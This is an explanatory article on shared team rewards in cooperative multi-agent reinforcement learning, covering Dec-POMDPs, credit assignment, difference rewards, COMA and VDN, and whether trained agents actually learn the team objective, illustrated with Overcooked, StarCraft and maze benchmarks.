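# Shared team reward in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, and whether agents learn the team objective

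## What is a shared team reward, and what would it mean to learn the team's objective?

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error to do a task together. During training, every agent receives the same team reward, a number that measures how well the group is doing. A shared reward suits a distributed system run by one operator who can state an overall goal for it, such as reducing traffic, as Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) note in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*. Most of the research uses games and simulated robots, but since 2025 developers have also trained teams of language models this way.

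Saying that a successful team "learned the team's objective" can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning may be poor evidence for another. A small example is enough to distinguish them.

### Two cooks and one reward

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks move around a kitchen laid out on a grid. They place three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each delivery earns both cooks 20 points, whoever did the work. The experiments scored the cooks over 400 time steps.

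Each cook is an agent. Its observation is what it sees at a given step, which in this version of the game is the whole kitchen. It chooses one of six actions: four moves, doing nothing, and "interact", whose effect depends on what the cook is facing. The cook's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, here a neural network. The return is the total reward from some moment until the end of the episode, so a pair that delivers thirteen soups in that time has a return of 260. A value function estimates the expected return from a given situation. The estimate should be higher when a cook stands beside a finished soup with a dish in hand than when every pot is empty.

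One common way to train such a policy is the policy gradient. The cooks play an episode, and for each action the algorithm works out $G$, the return from that step onward. It then adjusts the network's weights $\psi$:

$$\psi \leftarrow \psi + \alpha\,\gamma^{t}\,\bigl(G - b(h)\bigr)\,\nabla \log \pi_{\psi}(a \mid h)$$

Here $h$ is what the agent has seen and done so far, $a$ is the action it took, $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment and $\gamma$ discounts later steps. The baseline $b(h)$ is usually the estimated value. The action becomes more probable if the return $G$ is above this estimate and less probable if it is below. In a team, every agent receives the same $G$. A cook that walks into a wall while its partner serves a soup therefore gets the same return as the partner. Working out how much each agent contributed is called the credit assignment problem.

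### The formal model

The standard model of such a team is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by these parts:

- a set of $n$ agents;
- a set of states, each a full description of the situation (where the cooks stand, what they hold, what is in each pot), with a probability for each starting state;
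- a set of actions for each agent, whose simultaneous choices form the joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after a joint action;
- a set of observations for each agent, and a function that gives their probabilities;
- one reward function $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ for the whole team;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, or a fixed number of steps, or both.

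An agent that sees only part of the state may need to remember what came before, so its policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ acts on its own history $h_i$ of actions and observations. The agents' policies taken together are the joint policy, and training looks for the one with the highest expected return:

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n} \; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\Bigr]$$

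The search covers only joint policies in which each agent acts on its own history, and this restriction makes the problem very hard. With two agents, two actions, two possible observations and five steps, Amato's counting formula gives $2^{31}$ deterministic policies per agent and $2^{62}$ pairs, about 4.6 quintillion. Finding the best joint policy is NEXP-complete, which in practice means the computation required can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the problem.

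The original Overcooked is an easy special case, because both cooks see everything. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) added new kitchens that restrict each cook's view and hide some information. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) later used one of these kitchens, in which only one cook sees the recipe. The other has to work out the dish from the ingredients its partner carries and puts in the pot.

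### Who sees what, and when

The Dec-POMDP limits what agents know when they act. It leaves open what the training algorithm may know, and there are three usual answers.

Approaches range from central control to independent learning. A central controller receives all the observations and issues all the actions, in training and afterwards. This turns the team into a single agent with a very large set of choices. Two cooks with six actions each have 36 joint actions, and ten cooks would have about 60 million. In independent learning, each agent learns from its own history and the common reward, and treats its teammates as part of the environment. That environment keeps changing because the teammates are learning too.

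Centralized training with decentralized execution (CTDE) lies in between. The algorithm may use every agent's history and even the true state during training, but each agent's final policy acts only on that agent's own history. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) gave an early deep-learning version. It trained the agents with a critic, a value estimator that received the observations and actions of all the agents, and dropped the critic after training. As far as Amato knows, nobody has formally defined CTDE. Amato uses the term for any method that gives agents information or coordination during learning that they lack when they act, which includes sharing one set of network weights among all the agents.

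Amato also points out that the algorithm uses the reward to compare policies. The policies do not take the reward as an input, so the agents can go on acting where there is none. Removing the reward after training will not change how the cooks behave. If a deployed cook is pursuing soups in any sense, whatever drives that pursuit must be in its weights.

### The usual testing grounds

Four families of benchmark supply much of the evidence:

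- SMAC, from Samvelyan and colleagues, gives each unit in a StarCraft II battle its own agent with a limited field of view, and sets the team against the game's built-in AI.
- Overcooked is the soup kitchen, in its original form and in the version with hidden information.
- Hanabi is a card game for two to five players who see everyone's cards except their own, give one another a limited number of hints, and share a score of up to 25. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed it as a benchmark in *The Hanabi Challenge*.
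- The multi-particle environments, which Lowe and colleagues released, put simple agents on a flat plane with tasks such as covering a set of landmarks, or guiding a listener to a landmark that only the speaker can identify.

### Four claims

The team objective is the quantity that the team reward measures, considered as something a team or an agent might pursue outside training too. For the cooks it is soups delivered. People who say that a team learned its objective may have any of these in mind:

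1. Developers trained the agents on the team reward.
2. The joint policy scores well on that reward, or as well as any joint policy could.
3. The team behaves like a single optimizer of the team objective when circumstances change.
4. Each agent represents the team objective and pursues it.

Agents can be trained on a shared reward and still score poorly on it. In Forced Coordination, a kitchen layout used by Carroll and colleagues, neither cook can serve a dish alone. Two beginners who act at random may never complete the whole chain from onion to counter. Every return is then zero, so the policy gradient provides no learning signal and the cooks never learn to deliver soup. To speed up learning, Carroll and colleagues added small rewards for intermediate steps, such as putting an onion in a pot, and gradually reduced them to zero during training. SMAC keeps such rewards permanently: the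 goal is to win battles, but the default reward also gives points for damage dealt and enemies killed. A claim that agents were trained on the team reward should therefore specify which reward the developers used.

A team can also do well without finding the best joint policy. Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs of cooks in the ordinary way in the Coordination Ring kitchen, and the pairs averaged 214 points. Pairs trained on the same reward from more varied starting positions averaged 269. A joint policy may be stable, meaning that neither cook could do better by changing alone, even when a better joint policy exists.

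A team can score well even if none of its agents is an optimizer. If a kitchen always starts the same way and nothing in it is random, some optimal joint policy needs no observations, only the time step and the agent's identity, a result Gessler and colleagues take from earlier work on StarCraft. Two cooks could then reach the top score by replaying two fixed lists of moves. If the onion dispenser is moved by one square, the same lists may produce nothing.

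That is an extreme case, but milder ones seem to be common. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) trained agents with and without memory on 37 scenarios from all four families above and a set of simulated robot bodies. Memory reliably improved scores in only 16 of them. In the other 21, a high score doesn't show that the agents were inferring hidden facts from the past, which is much of what makes the general problem hard. The study used two training algorithms, and better ones might get more out of memory. The researchers judge that the algorithms failed to exploit it in Hanabi.

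**A team can act like a single optimizer even if its agents don't share that optimizer's goal.** Suppose one cook only carries onions to the nearest pot with room, and the other only dishes up finished soups and serves them. If we move the pots, add another, or lengthen a corridor, both rules still work, and the pair keeps delivering soups at close to the best rate. Anyone who assumed that the pair was maximizing soups would predict its behavior well. Yet the onion carrier's rule contains nothing about soups. If we pair it with a second onion carrier, the two will fill every pot and never serve the soup.

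*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives an example of the same split from nature. It may be unreasonable to model a single termite as having the goal of building a mound, but that goal can predict the colony's behavior very well. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026), which studies when a group counts as one agent, describes the AI safety risk that several simple AI systems inadvertently form a larger agent whose goals differ from those of every member.

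Training can easily produce an onion carrier. While its partner reliably serves, the number of onions in pots and the number of soups delivered rise together, so a cook that pursues either one earns the same reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the single-agent version, in which features that correlate with the reward in training stop correlating with it later, and the agent competently pursues the wrong one.

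The last of the four claims also does not imply the rest. Two cooks might each represent soups and pursue them, but still keep colliding because one expects to circle the kitchen clockwise and the other counterclockwise. Each is following its part of a plan that would work if the other cook followed the same plan.

### Changing the world and changing the teammates

A single optimizer here means a system whose behavior is well predicted by assuming that it picks joint actions to raise one objective, including in situations changed since training. A team that makes soups clumsily may still fit this definition. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) turns this idea into a score for one policy and one known utility function. It compares the policy with a set of models that covers every level of competence at raising that utility, so imperfect agents can also count as goal-directed. A policy that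 reliably lowers the utility can score just as high, so anyone claiming that a team is trying to raise an objective has to check the direction separately.

Testing the third claim therefore means changing the environment while keeping the team together. The change is useful if pursuing the objective now requires different actions from the old routine. In one of their kitchens, Carroll and colleagues noticed that agents trained with copies of themselves used only the top pot. An experimenter could close that pot. If the pair moved to the bottom pot, it would be acting as agents maximizing soup production would, but not if it kept bringing onions to the closed one. If the pair froze, the result would be harder to interpret, because the agents might just have lost their skills in an unfamiliar situation. The range of changes also matters, because the onion carrier and its serving partner cope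 with relocated pots but would do badly in a kitchen where the onions are so far away that both cooks should fetch them.

A natural way to test the fourth claim is to keep one agent and change its teammates. The top-pot agents were tested this way when they played with people, who used both pots. The agent would stand waiting for the human to deliver soup from the top pot while the human filled the bottom one. It seems to have learned a role but no wider goal.

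But failure with a new partner has other possible causes, such as the new situations that partner brings. Gessler and colleagues measured how much these situations matter by pairing agents from separate training runs, a procedure known as cross-play. The "varied starts" columns show results for agents that trained from a wider range of kitchen situations, but still only with their own partners.

| Kitchen | Own partner | New partner | Own partner, varied starts | New partner, varied starts |
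|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Almost all of the loss disappeared in Forced Coordination, and much of it disappeared in the last two kitchens. Many of the original agents were failing because they had never seen the kitchen in that state. Those failures show a lack of skill and give little evidence about the agents' goals.

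An agent can have the right goal and still perform poorly because it has the wrong beliefs about its teammate. Carroll and colleagues tested a planning program that pursued the team objective by construction, since at every step it computed a near-optimal joint plan for delivering dishes. It did far worse with a model of human play than with a copy of itself, apparently in large part because it expected its partner to move optimally. It improved when given the correct model of its partner.

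Success with a new partner can also be misleading. In the kitchen where the top-pot agents stood waiting for humans, Gessler and colleagues found no loss in cross-play, with agents scoring 278 points with either their training partner or a new one. They suggest that the kitchen allows few high-scoring strategies, in which case separate training runs would tend to reach compatible ones. Changing partners is informative only if the new partner doesn't do something the old one always did. For example, a partner who never serves soup would reveal that an agent has learned only to carry onions.

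The other way to examine the fourth claim is to look inside one agent. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from the network's internal activity, such as whether a soup is about to reach the counter. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the agent acts on it. To test that, researchers can change the internal activity and see whether the agent behaves differently.

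## How can an agent tell what it contributed to a shared reward?

For two cooks, sharing one return is a nuisance. In a large team it can hide an agent's own effect almost completely.

Suppose the team reward is a sum of $n$ contributions, one from each agent: $R = X_1 + \dots + X_n$. Suppose also that the contributions are independent of one another and that each has variance $\sigma^2$. Then $R$ has variance $n\sigma^2$, its covariance with any single contribution is $\sigma^2$, and the correlation between the two is

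$$\mathrm{corr}(R, X_i) = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma \cdot \sigma\sqrt{n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If the team reward is the sum of independent contributions with equal variance, the correlation between one agent's contribution and the reward is about 0.71 for two agents and 0.1 for 100. In the 100-agent team, an agent's own contribution therefore explains 1% of the variance in the reward. The agent can average over more episodes, but the number it needs to detect an effect of a given size grows roughly in proportion to the size of the team.

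The shared reward is a noisy learning signal for each agent, but it is correct on average. Amato cites a proof from 2000 that when agents learn at the same time from the same episodes, each following its own policy gradient, their combined steps follow the gradient of the team's expected return. Under mild assumptions, the team will therefore reach a local optimum. For policy gradients, then, better credit assignment mostly helps agents estimate the same gradient from fewer episodes.

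### Learning alongside other learners

Agents that learn values independently have no such guarantee. In Q-learning, an agent keeps an estimate $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$ of the return it can expect from taking action $a_i$ with history $h_i$. It updates this estimate from experience and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. But the right value changes as its teammates learn. For example, fetching a dish is worthless until the other cook starts filling pots, so an agent that tried it early on may have learned to avoid it. Amato notes that it is still an open question under what assumptions independent Q-learners converge, and to what.

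Teammates also explore by trying random actions, so a good action can have a bad result. Hysteretic Q-learning deals with this by using a smaller learning rate for outcomes that are worse than expected, since a teammate's exploration may have caused them. An earlier method ignored bad outcomes altogether. This works if nothing in the environment is random, but otherwise the agent mistakes a lucky reward for a reliable one.

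An agent can also receive rewards for things it neither did nor saw. In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) studied pairs of agents in small mazes. Each agent saw only four squares ahead and two to either side. In a game called Fetch, the team earned 3 points when either agent picked up an object and 5 when it brought the object back. An agent turning on the spot in an empty corridor could receive 5 points because its partner had just made a delivery out of sight. Nothing in the agent's own history explains the reward, so it raises its estimate of the value of turning on the spot.

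### The lazy agent

Sunehag and colleagues found that a central controller consistently failed on their relatively simple tasks. In one experiment, it settled on an inefficient policy in which one agent was active and the other did almost nothing, which they call the lazy-agent problem. Once one agent has learned something useful, the other's exploration interferes with it and lowers the team reward, so training discourages the second agent from exploring.

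A footnote in "Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning" gives an example from soccer. Two players learn from the number of goals their team scores, and one becomes a better shot than the other. When the weaker player shoots, the result is worse on average, so that player learns to stop shooting.

At the players' current skill levels, the weaker player is right to learn to pass instead of shooting. Suppose the stronger player scores on 30% of shots and the weaker on 10%. If a pass would have let the stronger player shoot, the weaker player's shot lowers the team's expected score by 0.2 goals. A perfect measure of each player's contribution would give the same result. But the weaker player then never gets to practice shooting, and more accurate credit doesn't change that.

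Across seven tasks, Sunehag and colleagues got much better results from networks that learn the team's value as a sum of per-agent utilities than from either the central controller or independent learners. But in the version of Fetch with a single narrow corridor, one of the two agents still became lazy when they had separate networks. Sharing one set of weights helped, presumably because both agents then had anything that either one learned.

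### Difference rewards

The obvious alternative, rewarding each agent only for what it does itself, can lower the team's score. In Checkers, another of the maze games, the first player scores 10 points for the team by eating an apple and loses 10 by eating a lemon. The second player scores or loses only 1. A wall of lemons separates both players from the apples. The team does best if the second player eats lemons to clear a path and leaves the apples to the first. If the second player received only its own points, it would learn to eat apples and avoid lemons.

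A difference reward keeps the team's interest and removes most of the noise. It is the team reward minus the reward that the team would have received if the agent had been absent, or had taken some default action $c_i$:

$$D_i = R(s, \mathbf{a}) - R\bigl(s, (\mathbf{a}_{-i}, c_i)\bigr)$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ stands for the teammates' actions. The subtracted term doesn't depend on agent $i$'s action, so if the agent switches to another action and $D_i$ rises by 2, $R$ has also risen by 2. Most of the teammates' contribution appears in both terms and cancels. When the reward is a plain sum of independent contributions, everything cancels except the agent's own part. If the default's contribution is also constant, the correlation rises from $1/\sqrt{n}$ to 1.

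Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, call a system "factored" if any change by an agent that raises its private reward also raises the team reward, and vice versa. They use "learnability" for how much more strongly an agent's private reward responds to its own choices than to the other agents' choices. Giving every agent the team reward makes a system factored, but in a large team learnability is low.

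Their test case was a bar that is dull when nearly empty and unpleasant when crowded. In one version, each of 60 agents picks one night of the week, and a night with $y$ visitors yields a total enjoyment of $y e^{-y/3}$. This peaks at three visitors. The best arrangement is therefore rather brutal: three agents go on each of six nights, and the other 42 crowd into the seventh, which they ruin. Consider one of the 42 who is thinking of moving to a quiet night:

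- Its own share of the enjoyment would rise from almost nothing to about 0.26, so an agent paid for its own enjoyment would move.
- The team's total would fall by 0.05, from about 6.62 to 6.57. An agent paid the team reward has a reason to stay, but can easily miss so small a change while 59 others are also trying things out.
- Its difference reward, with staying at home as the default, is about −0.05 on the quiet night and almost exactly 0 on the crowded one. It should stay, and can see so directly.

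In the experiments, agents that learned from the plain team reward did poorly in every version of the problem. Wolpert and Tumer got good results in every version when they compared each agent's action with a default that averaged the possible actions. With "attends every night" as the default, agents did poorly if they were supposed to attend only a few nights.

Most of the computation goes into finding out what reward the team would have received if an agent had acted differently. Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023) simulated this directly in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL* to diagnose trained teams. At each step they made a copy of the environment for every agent, replaced that agent's action with doing nothing, and recorded the drop in reward. The computation grows in proportion to the number of agents. The Shapley value, a standard measure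 from game theory, takes much more computation because it averages an agent's contribution over every possible subgroup of its teammates, and each agent in a team of ten has 512 such subgroups. The two measures correlated strongly, but the simpler one requires a simulator that can be copied at any moment, so they replaced StarCraft II with a lightweight imitation.

Comparing rewards one step at a time also misses actions that only lead to reward later. In Overcooked, the team would not have received the 20 points for a soup if the server had done nothing at the step when it delivered it, so the server gets all the credit. The cook who brought the onions gets none, because the team reward at those steps would have been zero whether or not it brought them.

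### COMA: counterfactuals from a learned critic

*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar et al., 2017) replaces the simulator with a learned estimate. Its method, COMA, trains a centralized critic $Q(s, \mathbf{a})$ to estimate the return after the team takes joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$. Because the critic estimates returns rather than single rewards, the cook who fills a pot can get credit for a soup that someone serves later.

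Training repeats these steps:

1. The agents play with their current policies while the algorithm records states, histories, actions and rewards.
2. The algorithm moves the critic's estimates toward the returns that followed.
3. For each agent, it gives the critic the state and the actions that the teammates actually took. The critic produces one value for each action that the agent could have taken.
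4. The algorithm averages these values, weighting each action by its probability under the agent's current policy. This average is the counterfactual baseline.
5. It subtracts the baseline from the value of the action that the agent took, and uses the result to adjust the agent's policy.

The result is the agent's advantage:

$$A_i(s, \mathbf{a}) = Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\, Q\bigl(s, (\mathbf{a}_{-i}, a_i')\bigr)$$

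COMA's counterfactual advantage resembles a difference reward whose default is whatever the agent would typically have done, so the designer doesn't have to choose one. To keep the computation small, the critic takes the teammates' actions as inputs and has only one output for each of the agent's own actions. A network with one output for every joint action would be impractically large for a big team.

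Suppose two agents can each push a heavy box or rest, and each pushes with probability 0.5. $Q$ is 10 if both push, 4 if only one does and 0 if neither does. If agent 1 rests while agent 2 pushes, both receive 4. Given that agent 2 pushed, agent 1's options were worth 10 (push) and 4 (rest), an average of 7, so agent 1's advantage is 4 − 7 = −3. Given that agent 1 rested, agent 2's options were worth 4 (push) and 0 (rest), an average of 2, so agent 2's advantage is 4 − 2 = +2.

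The table compares this with an ordinary baseline that subtracts the overall average return, 4.5, for both agents.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Return | Return minus 4.5 | Agent 1's COMA advantage | Agent 2's COMA advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pushes | pushes | 10 | +5.5 | +3 | +3 |
| rests | pushes | 4 | −0.5 | −3 | +2 |
| pushes | rests | 4 | −0.5 | +2 | −3 |
| rests | rests | 0 | −4.5 | −2 | −2 |

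With the ordinary baseline, an agent that pushes alone gets an advantage of −0.5 and becomes slightly less likely to push again. Under COMA, pushing always has a positive advantage and resting always has a negative one.

### Why the baseline does no harm

Subtracting a different number for each agent might seem to change what the team is learning to do. It doesn't, because the baseline $b$ depends on the teammates' actions and on the agent's policy, but not on which action the agent happened to take. Hold the state, the histories and the teammates' actions fixed. The amount that $b$ contributes to the agent's expected gradient, apart from a minus sign, is

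$$\sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\, \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\, b \;=\; b \sum_{a_i} \nabla \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) \;=\; b\, \nabla 1 \;=\; 0$$

The first step uses the identity $\pi \nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi$. The second uses the fact that the probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Foerster and colleagues use this to show that, under standard assumptions about the critic and the learning rates, COMA converges to a local optimum of the team's expected return, as an ordinary policy gradient would.

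In the box example, the baseline makes the updates vary less without changing their average. Suppose a single weight controls how likely agent 1 is to push. When that probability is 0.5, each update moves the weight by half the advantage after a push and by minus half the advantage after a rest. With raw returns in place of the advantage, the four outcomes in the table move the weight by +5, −2, +2 and 0. With COMA's advantages, they move it by +1.5, +1.5, +1 and +1. Both sets average 1.25, but the raw returns produce larger swings, including one in the wrong direction.

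### COMA in StarCraft, and since

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the original StarCraft, where rerunning a moment with one action changed is impossible. Each unit was an agent and could see only as far as its weapons could shoot. Every agent received the same reward: damage dealt minus half the damage taken, plus 10 points for a kill and at least 200 for a win. They trained each method 35 times per scenario. These are the percentages of battles won:

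| Scenario | Independent learners (better of two versions) | Centralized critic, ordinary baseline | COMA, average | COMA, best agents | Scripted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56 | 83 | 87 | 98 | 35 |
| 5 marines | 63 | 71 | 81 | 95 | 66 |
| 5 wraiths | 57 | 76 | 82 | 98 | 70 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 27 | 39 | 47 | 65 | 63 |

Under the scripted rule, units ran into range and attacked one enemy at a time. This rule beat the average COMA team in the scenario with mixed units.

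COMA scored 4 to 10 points higher than the centralized critic with an ordinary baseline across all four scenarios, and the counterfactual baseline accounts for that difference. However, the 95% confidence intervals overlap in three of the scenarios. Centralizing the critic made a bigger difference than changing the baseline in every scenario except the one with five marines.

COMA has performed poorly in recent benchmarks. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) ranks it near the bottom, with competitive results in only three tasks, and in two of those every algorithm did badly. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports poor performance on every task it tried from SMAC and its successor. It repeats a suggestion that the cause may be relative overgeneralization, in which agents come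 to prefer an inferior action. Amato calls COMA very influential but no longer widely used. Researchers still use the idea of counterfactual credit, and have recently applied it to teams of language models.

Amato also points out that the critic sees the true state but not the agents' histories, which can make its estimates arbitrarily wrong when agents see only part of the state. In a classic test problem, a tiger waits behind one of two doors, and the agents can listen for it or open a door. An agent that has heard the tiger on the left ten times in a row is in a much better position than one that has heard nothing. But the state is the same in both cases, so the critic gives both the same estimate. Listening then appears to achieve nothing, and the agents learn to open a door without listening first. A critic that receives both the state and the histories avoids the problem. The proof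 that the baseline does no harm doesn't rule the problem out, because it covers only what the algorithm subtracts from $Q$, and errors in $Q$ itself still affect the policy.

### Hidden gifts

A critic can estimate the value of an action only if training has shown what the action leads to. Malenfant and Richards (2025), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, built a task in which this is hard to learn. Two agents in a small grid each have a door to unlock, but there is only one key. An agent receives a reward of 0.5 for opening its door, and each agent receives a further 1 if both doors are open. To get the further 1, the agent that uses the key first has to drop it for the other. Dropping the key is a "hidden gift" because each agent sees only the nine squares around it, and an agent that finds the key can't tell whether its partner left it there.

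This is a hard test of credit assignment, even though the reward is partly individual. Dropping the key leads to a reward only if the partner has already learned to find it, carry it to the right door and open the door, which it can't do early in training. An agent that drops the key too soon also loses the reward for its own door.

Malenfant and Richards trained nine algorithms on the task, including COMA, the value-decomposition methods VDN and QMIX, and MAPPO, a widely used method with a centralized critic. All nine ended up opening both doors less often than random agents. MAPPO agents learned to open their own doors but almost never let go of the key. COMA, VDN and QMIX agents lost even the individual rewards. Malenfant and Richards suspect that in methods that update the agents' values together, noise from unrewarded agents hid the useful signal.

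Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key made no difference, but adding each agent's own last action to its observation helped. All the agents had some memory, so when the collective reward arrived, they could now remember having dropped the key. Plain policy-gradient agents then did much better than random, though their success varied a lot. COMA, QMIX and MAPPO still failed.

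In the version published in 2026, Malenfant and Richards reduce this variation with a correction to the policy gradient. The correction is meant to account for the collective reward's dependence on the partner's policy, which changes during training. The most stable form of the correction uses only the agent's own policy as a stand-in for its partner's. It requires knowing in advance which part of the reward is individual and which is collective. Malenfant and Richards haven't established why MAPPO and related methods failed even with the extra input. The task is tiny, and richer observations might make the gifts easier to detect. Still, it is a clear case of simple learners succeeding where methods designed for credit assignment failed.

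### Sharing with more teammates

If sharing a reward creates so much noise, sharing it among fewer agents may be better. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023) studied agents that learn independently but receive the average of their team's individual rewards, and found two opposing effects.

Teammates can help an agent discover useful work that earns nothing directly. In one environment, visiting a switch turns on a reward that agents can collect elsewhere. A lone agent gets nothing when it visits the switch. If a teammate is collecting the reward at that moment, the agent at the switch immediately receives a share and learns that the switch is worth visiting.

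As the team grows, however, the average reward approaches a constant. Radke and colleagues prove that in the limit it carries no information about what the team did. An algorithm could scale the shrinking variation in the reward back up, but an agent's own effect would still be a smaller part of that variation, as it is when the reward is a sum of $n$ contributions.

In a slightly larger version of the switch environment, a single agent reached 25% of the best possible score and a pair reached 67%. Larger teams did worse. In Cleanup, where someone has to clean a river before apples will grow, teams of two and four did best. In the team of four, two agents picked apples while the other two cleaned opposite halves of the river. In a team of six, three agents cleaned, and two of them kept to the same stretch. Teams of two to four also did best in a third environment, where agents gather food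 and water.

In Cleanup, the average score per member might have fallen somewhat as teams grew even with perfect credit assignment, because more agents shared the same map. The switch result is stronger evidence because Radke and colleagues compared each team with the best that a team of its size could do. They also found that agents in larger Cleanup teams acted more randomly, which suggests that they had learned less. None of these agents had a centralized critic, and better credit assignment might well raise the best team size.

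### What the agent keeps

Difference rewards and COMA make the training signal a more accurate measure of how an action affects the team objective. But after training, the agent keeps only its policy, not the signal or the critic that estimated the team's return.

For the box pushers, the best such policy is to push. An agent can follow it without representing the box, its partner or the return of 10. Another agent might push because it predicts that the box will move. COMA would give both kinds of agent the same advantages as long as they acted alike.

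Precise credit may make a narrow role easier to learn. COMA's counterfactual varies the onion carrier's action while holding its partner's fixed, so a carrier whose partner reliably serves the soup would get a clear positive advantage for each useful onion. The carrier would be more likely to learn to represent soups in a kitchen where its best action depends on whether anyone will serve them.

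## How do VDN and QMIX split a team's value among its agents?

COMA keeps its estimate of the team's return in a critic, separate from the agents, whereas value decomposition builds the estimate from the agents' own networks. Each network gives a score, called the per-agent utility, to every action its agent could take, and a rule combines the scores of the chosen actions into one estimate for the team. Training corrects this combined estimate. After training, each agent takes the action with the highest utility.

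### VDN adds the utilities

The simplest rule is addition. Sunehag and colleagues used it in value-decomposition networks, or VDN:

$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(h_i, a_i)$$

$Q_{tot}$ estimates the return if agents with histories $\mathbf{h}$ take the joint action $\mathbf{a}$ and then act as well as they can. Each term depends on only one agent's history and action.

The algorithm applies ordinary Q-learning to the sum. It stores past episodes, draws a batch of steps from them and reduces the squared error. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write this loss out:

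$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{k} \bigl(y_k - Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}_k, \mathbf{a}_k; \theta)\bigr)^2, \qquad y_k = r_k + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}'_k, \mathbf{a}'; \theta^-)$$

The target $y_k$ is the team reward at that step plus the discounted value of the best joint action at the next step. The symbol $\theta^-$ denotes an older copy of the weights, which the algorithm refreshes from time to time so that the target doesn't change with every update.

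Here is one update, with made-up numbers, in the maze game Fetch, where the team earns 5 points when either agent brings an object back:

1. Agent 1 turns on the spot in an empty corridor, an action with utility 1. Agent 2 steps onto the drop-off point with an object, an action with utility 3. The sum is 4.
2. The team receives 5 points.
3. According to the older weights, each agent's best next action has a utility of 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the target is 5 + 0.9 × 2 = 6.8.
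4. The error is 6.8 − 4 = 2.8.
5. Raising either utility by 1 raises the sum by 1, so both receive the same correction. If each moves by a quarter of the error, they become 1.7 and 3.7, and the sum becomes 5.4.

Agent 1's utility for turning on the spot has just risen by 0.7, although the turn did nothing to earn the reward. This increase will be reversed, because agent 2 usually isn't making a delivery when agent 1 turns in that corridor, and the sum of their utilities is then too high. Only agent 2's network can distinguish the two cases, because agent 2 observes whether it is standing at the drop-off point with an object. Over many episodes, agent 2's utility therefore comes to predict the deliveries. The error at those moments shrinks toward zero, and so does the undeserved correction to agent 1. If agent 1 were an independent learner, it would still be unable to predict its partner's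 deliveries, and they would keep causing errors in its value estimates.

Addition is exactly right when the team reward is a sum $r_1(o_1, a_1) + r_2(o_2, a_2)$, in which each part depends on one agent's observation and action. The expected return then splits into the expected totals of $r_1$ and $r_2$. Each agent's total can still depend on what the other agent does, for instance if the other agent blocks a corridor. Sunehag and colleagues expect an agent's own history to matter more, and VDN leaves out the other agent's influence.

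### What the utilities tracked in the mazes

Sunehag and colleagues compared nine designs on seven two-player tasks, with ten training runs of 50,000 episodes each. Three tasks were maps for Fetch and three were maps for Switch. In Switch, the agents start at opposite ends and each scores a point for reaching the other side. If they meet in a narrow corridor, one has to back out. The seventh task was Checkers, the game with apples and lemons.

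VDN did best overall, but the additive split was not the only thing that affected its results. A central controller improved when its value was a sum of two parts, but it still did worse than separate agents with the same kind of sum. Agents learned the one-corridor version of Fetch perfectly when they shared weights and each received a label identifying it. The labels also helped in Switch, where two identical agents find it harder to settle which one gives way. Shared weights caused trouble in Checkers because one player's rewards are ten times the other's.

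The researchers then plotted the utilities of a trained pair during a game of Fetch. The sum rose before each team reward and dropped shortly afterward. Each change appeared mostly in one agent's utility. For example, agent 2's utility spiked just before agent 2 dropped off an object. The environment had never indicated which agent earned a reward. The plot covers only one pair in one game, and Fetch suits the method because each reward follows from one agent's action. But it shows that an agent's network trained on a team reward can learn to predict mainly that agent's own contribution.

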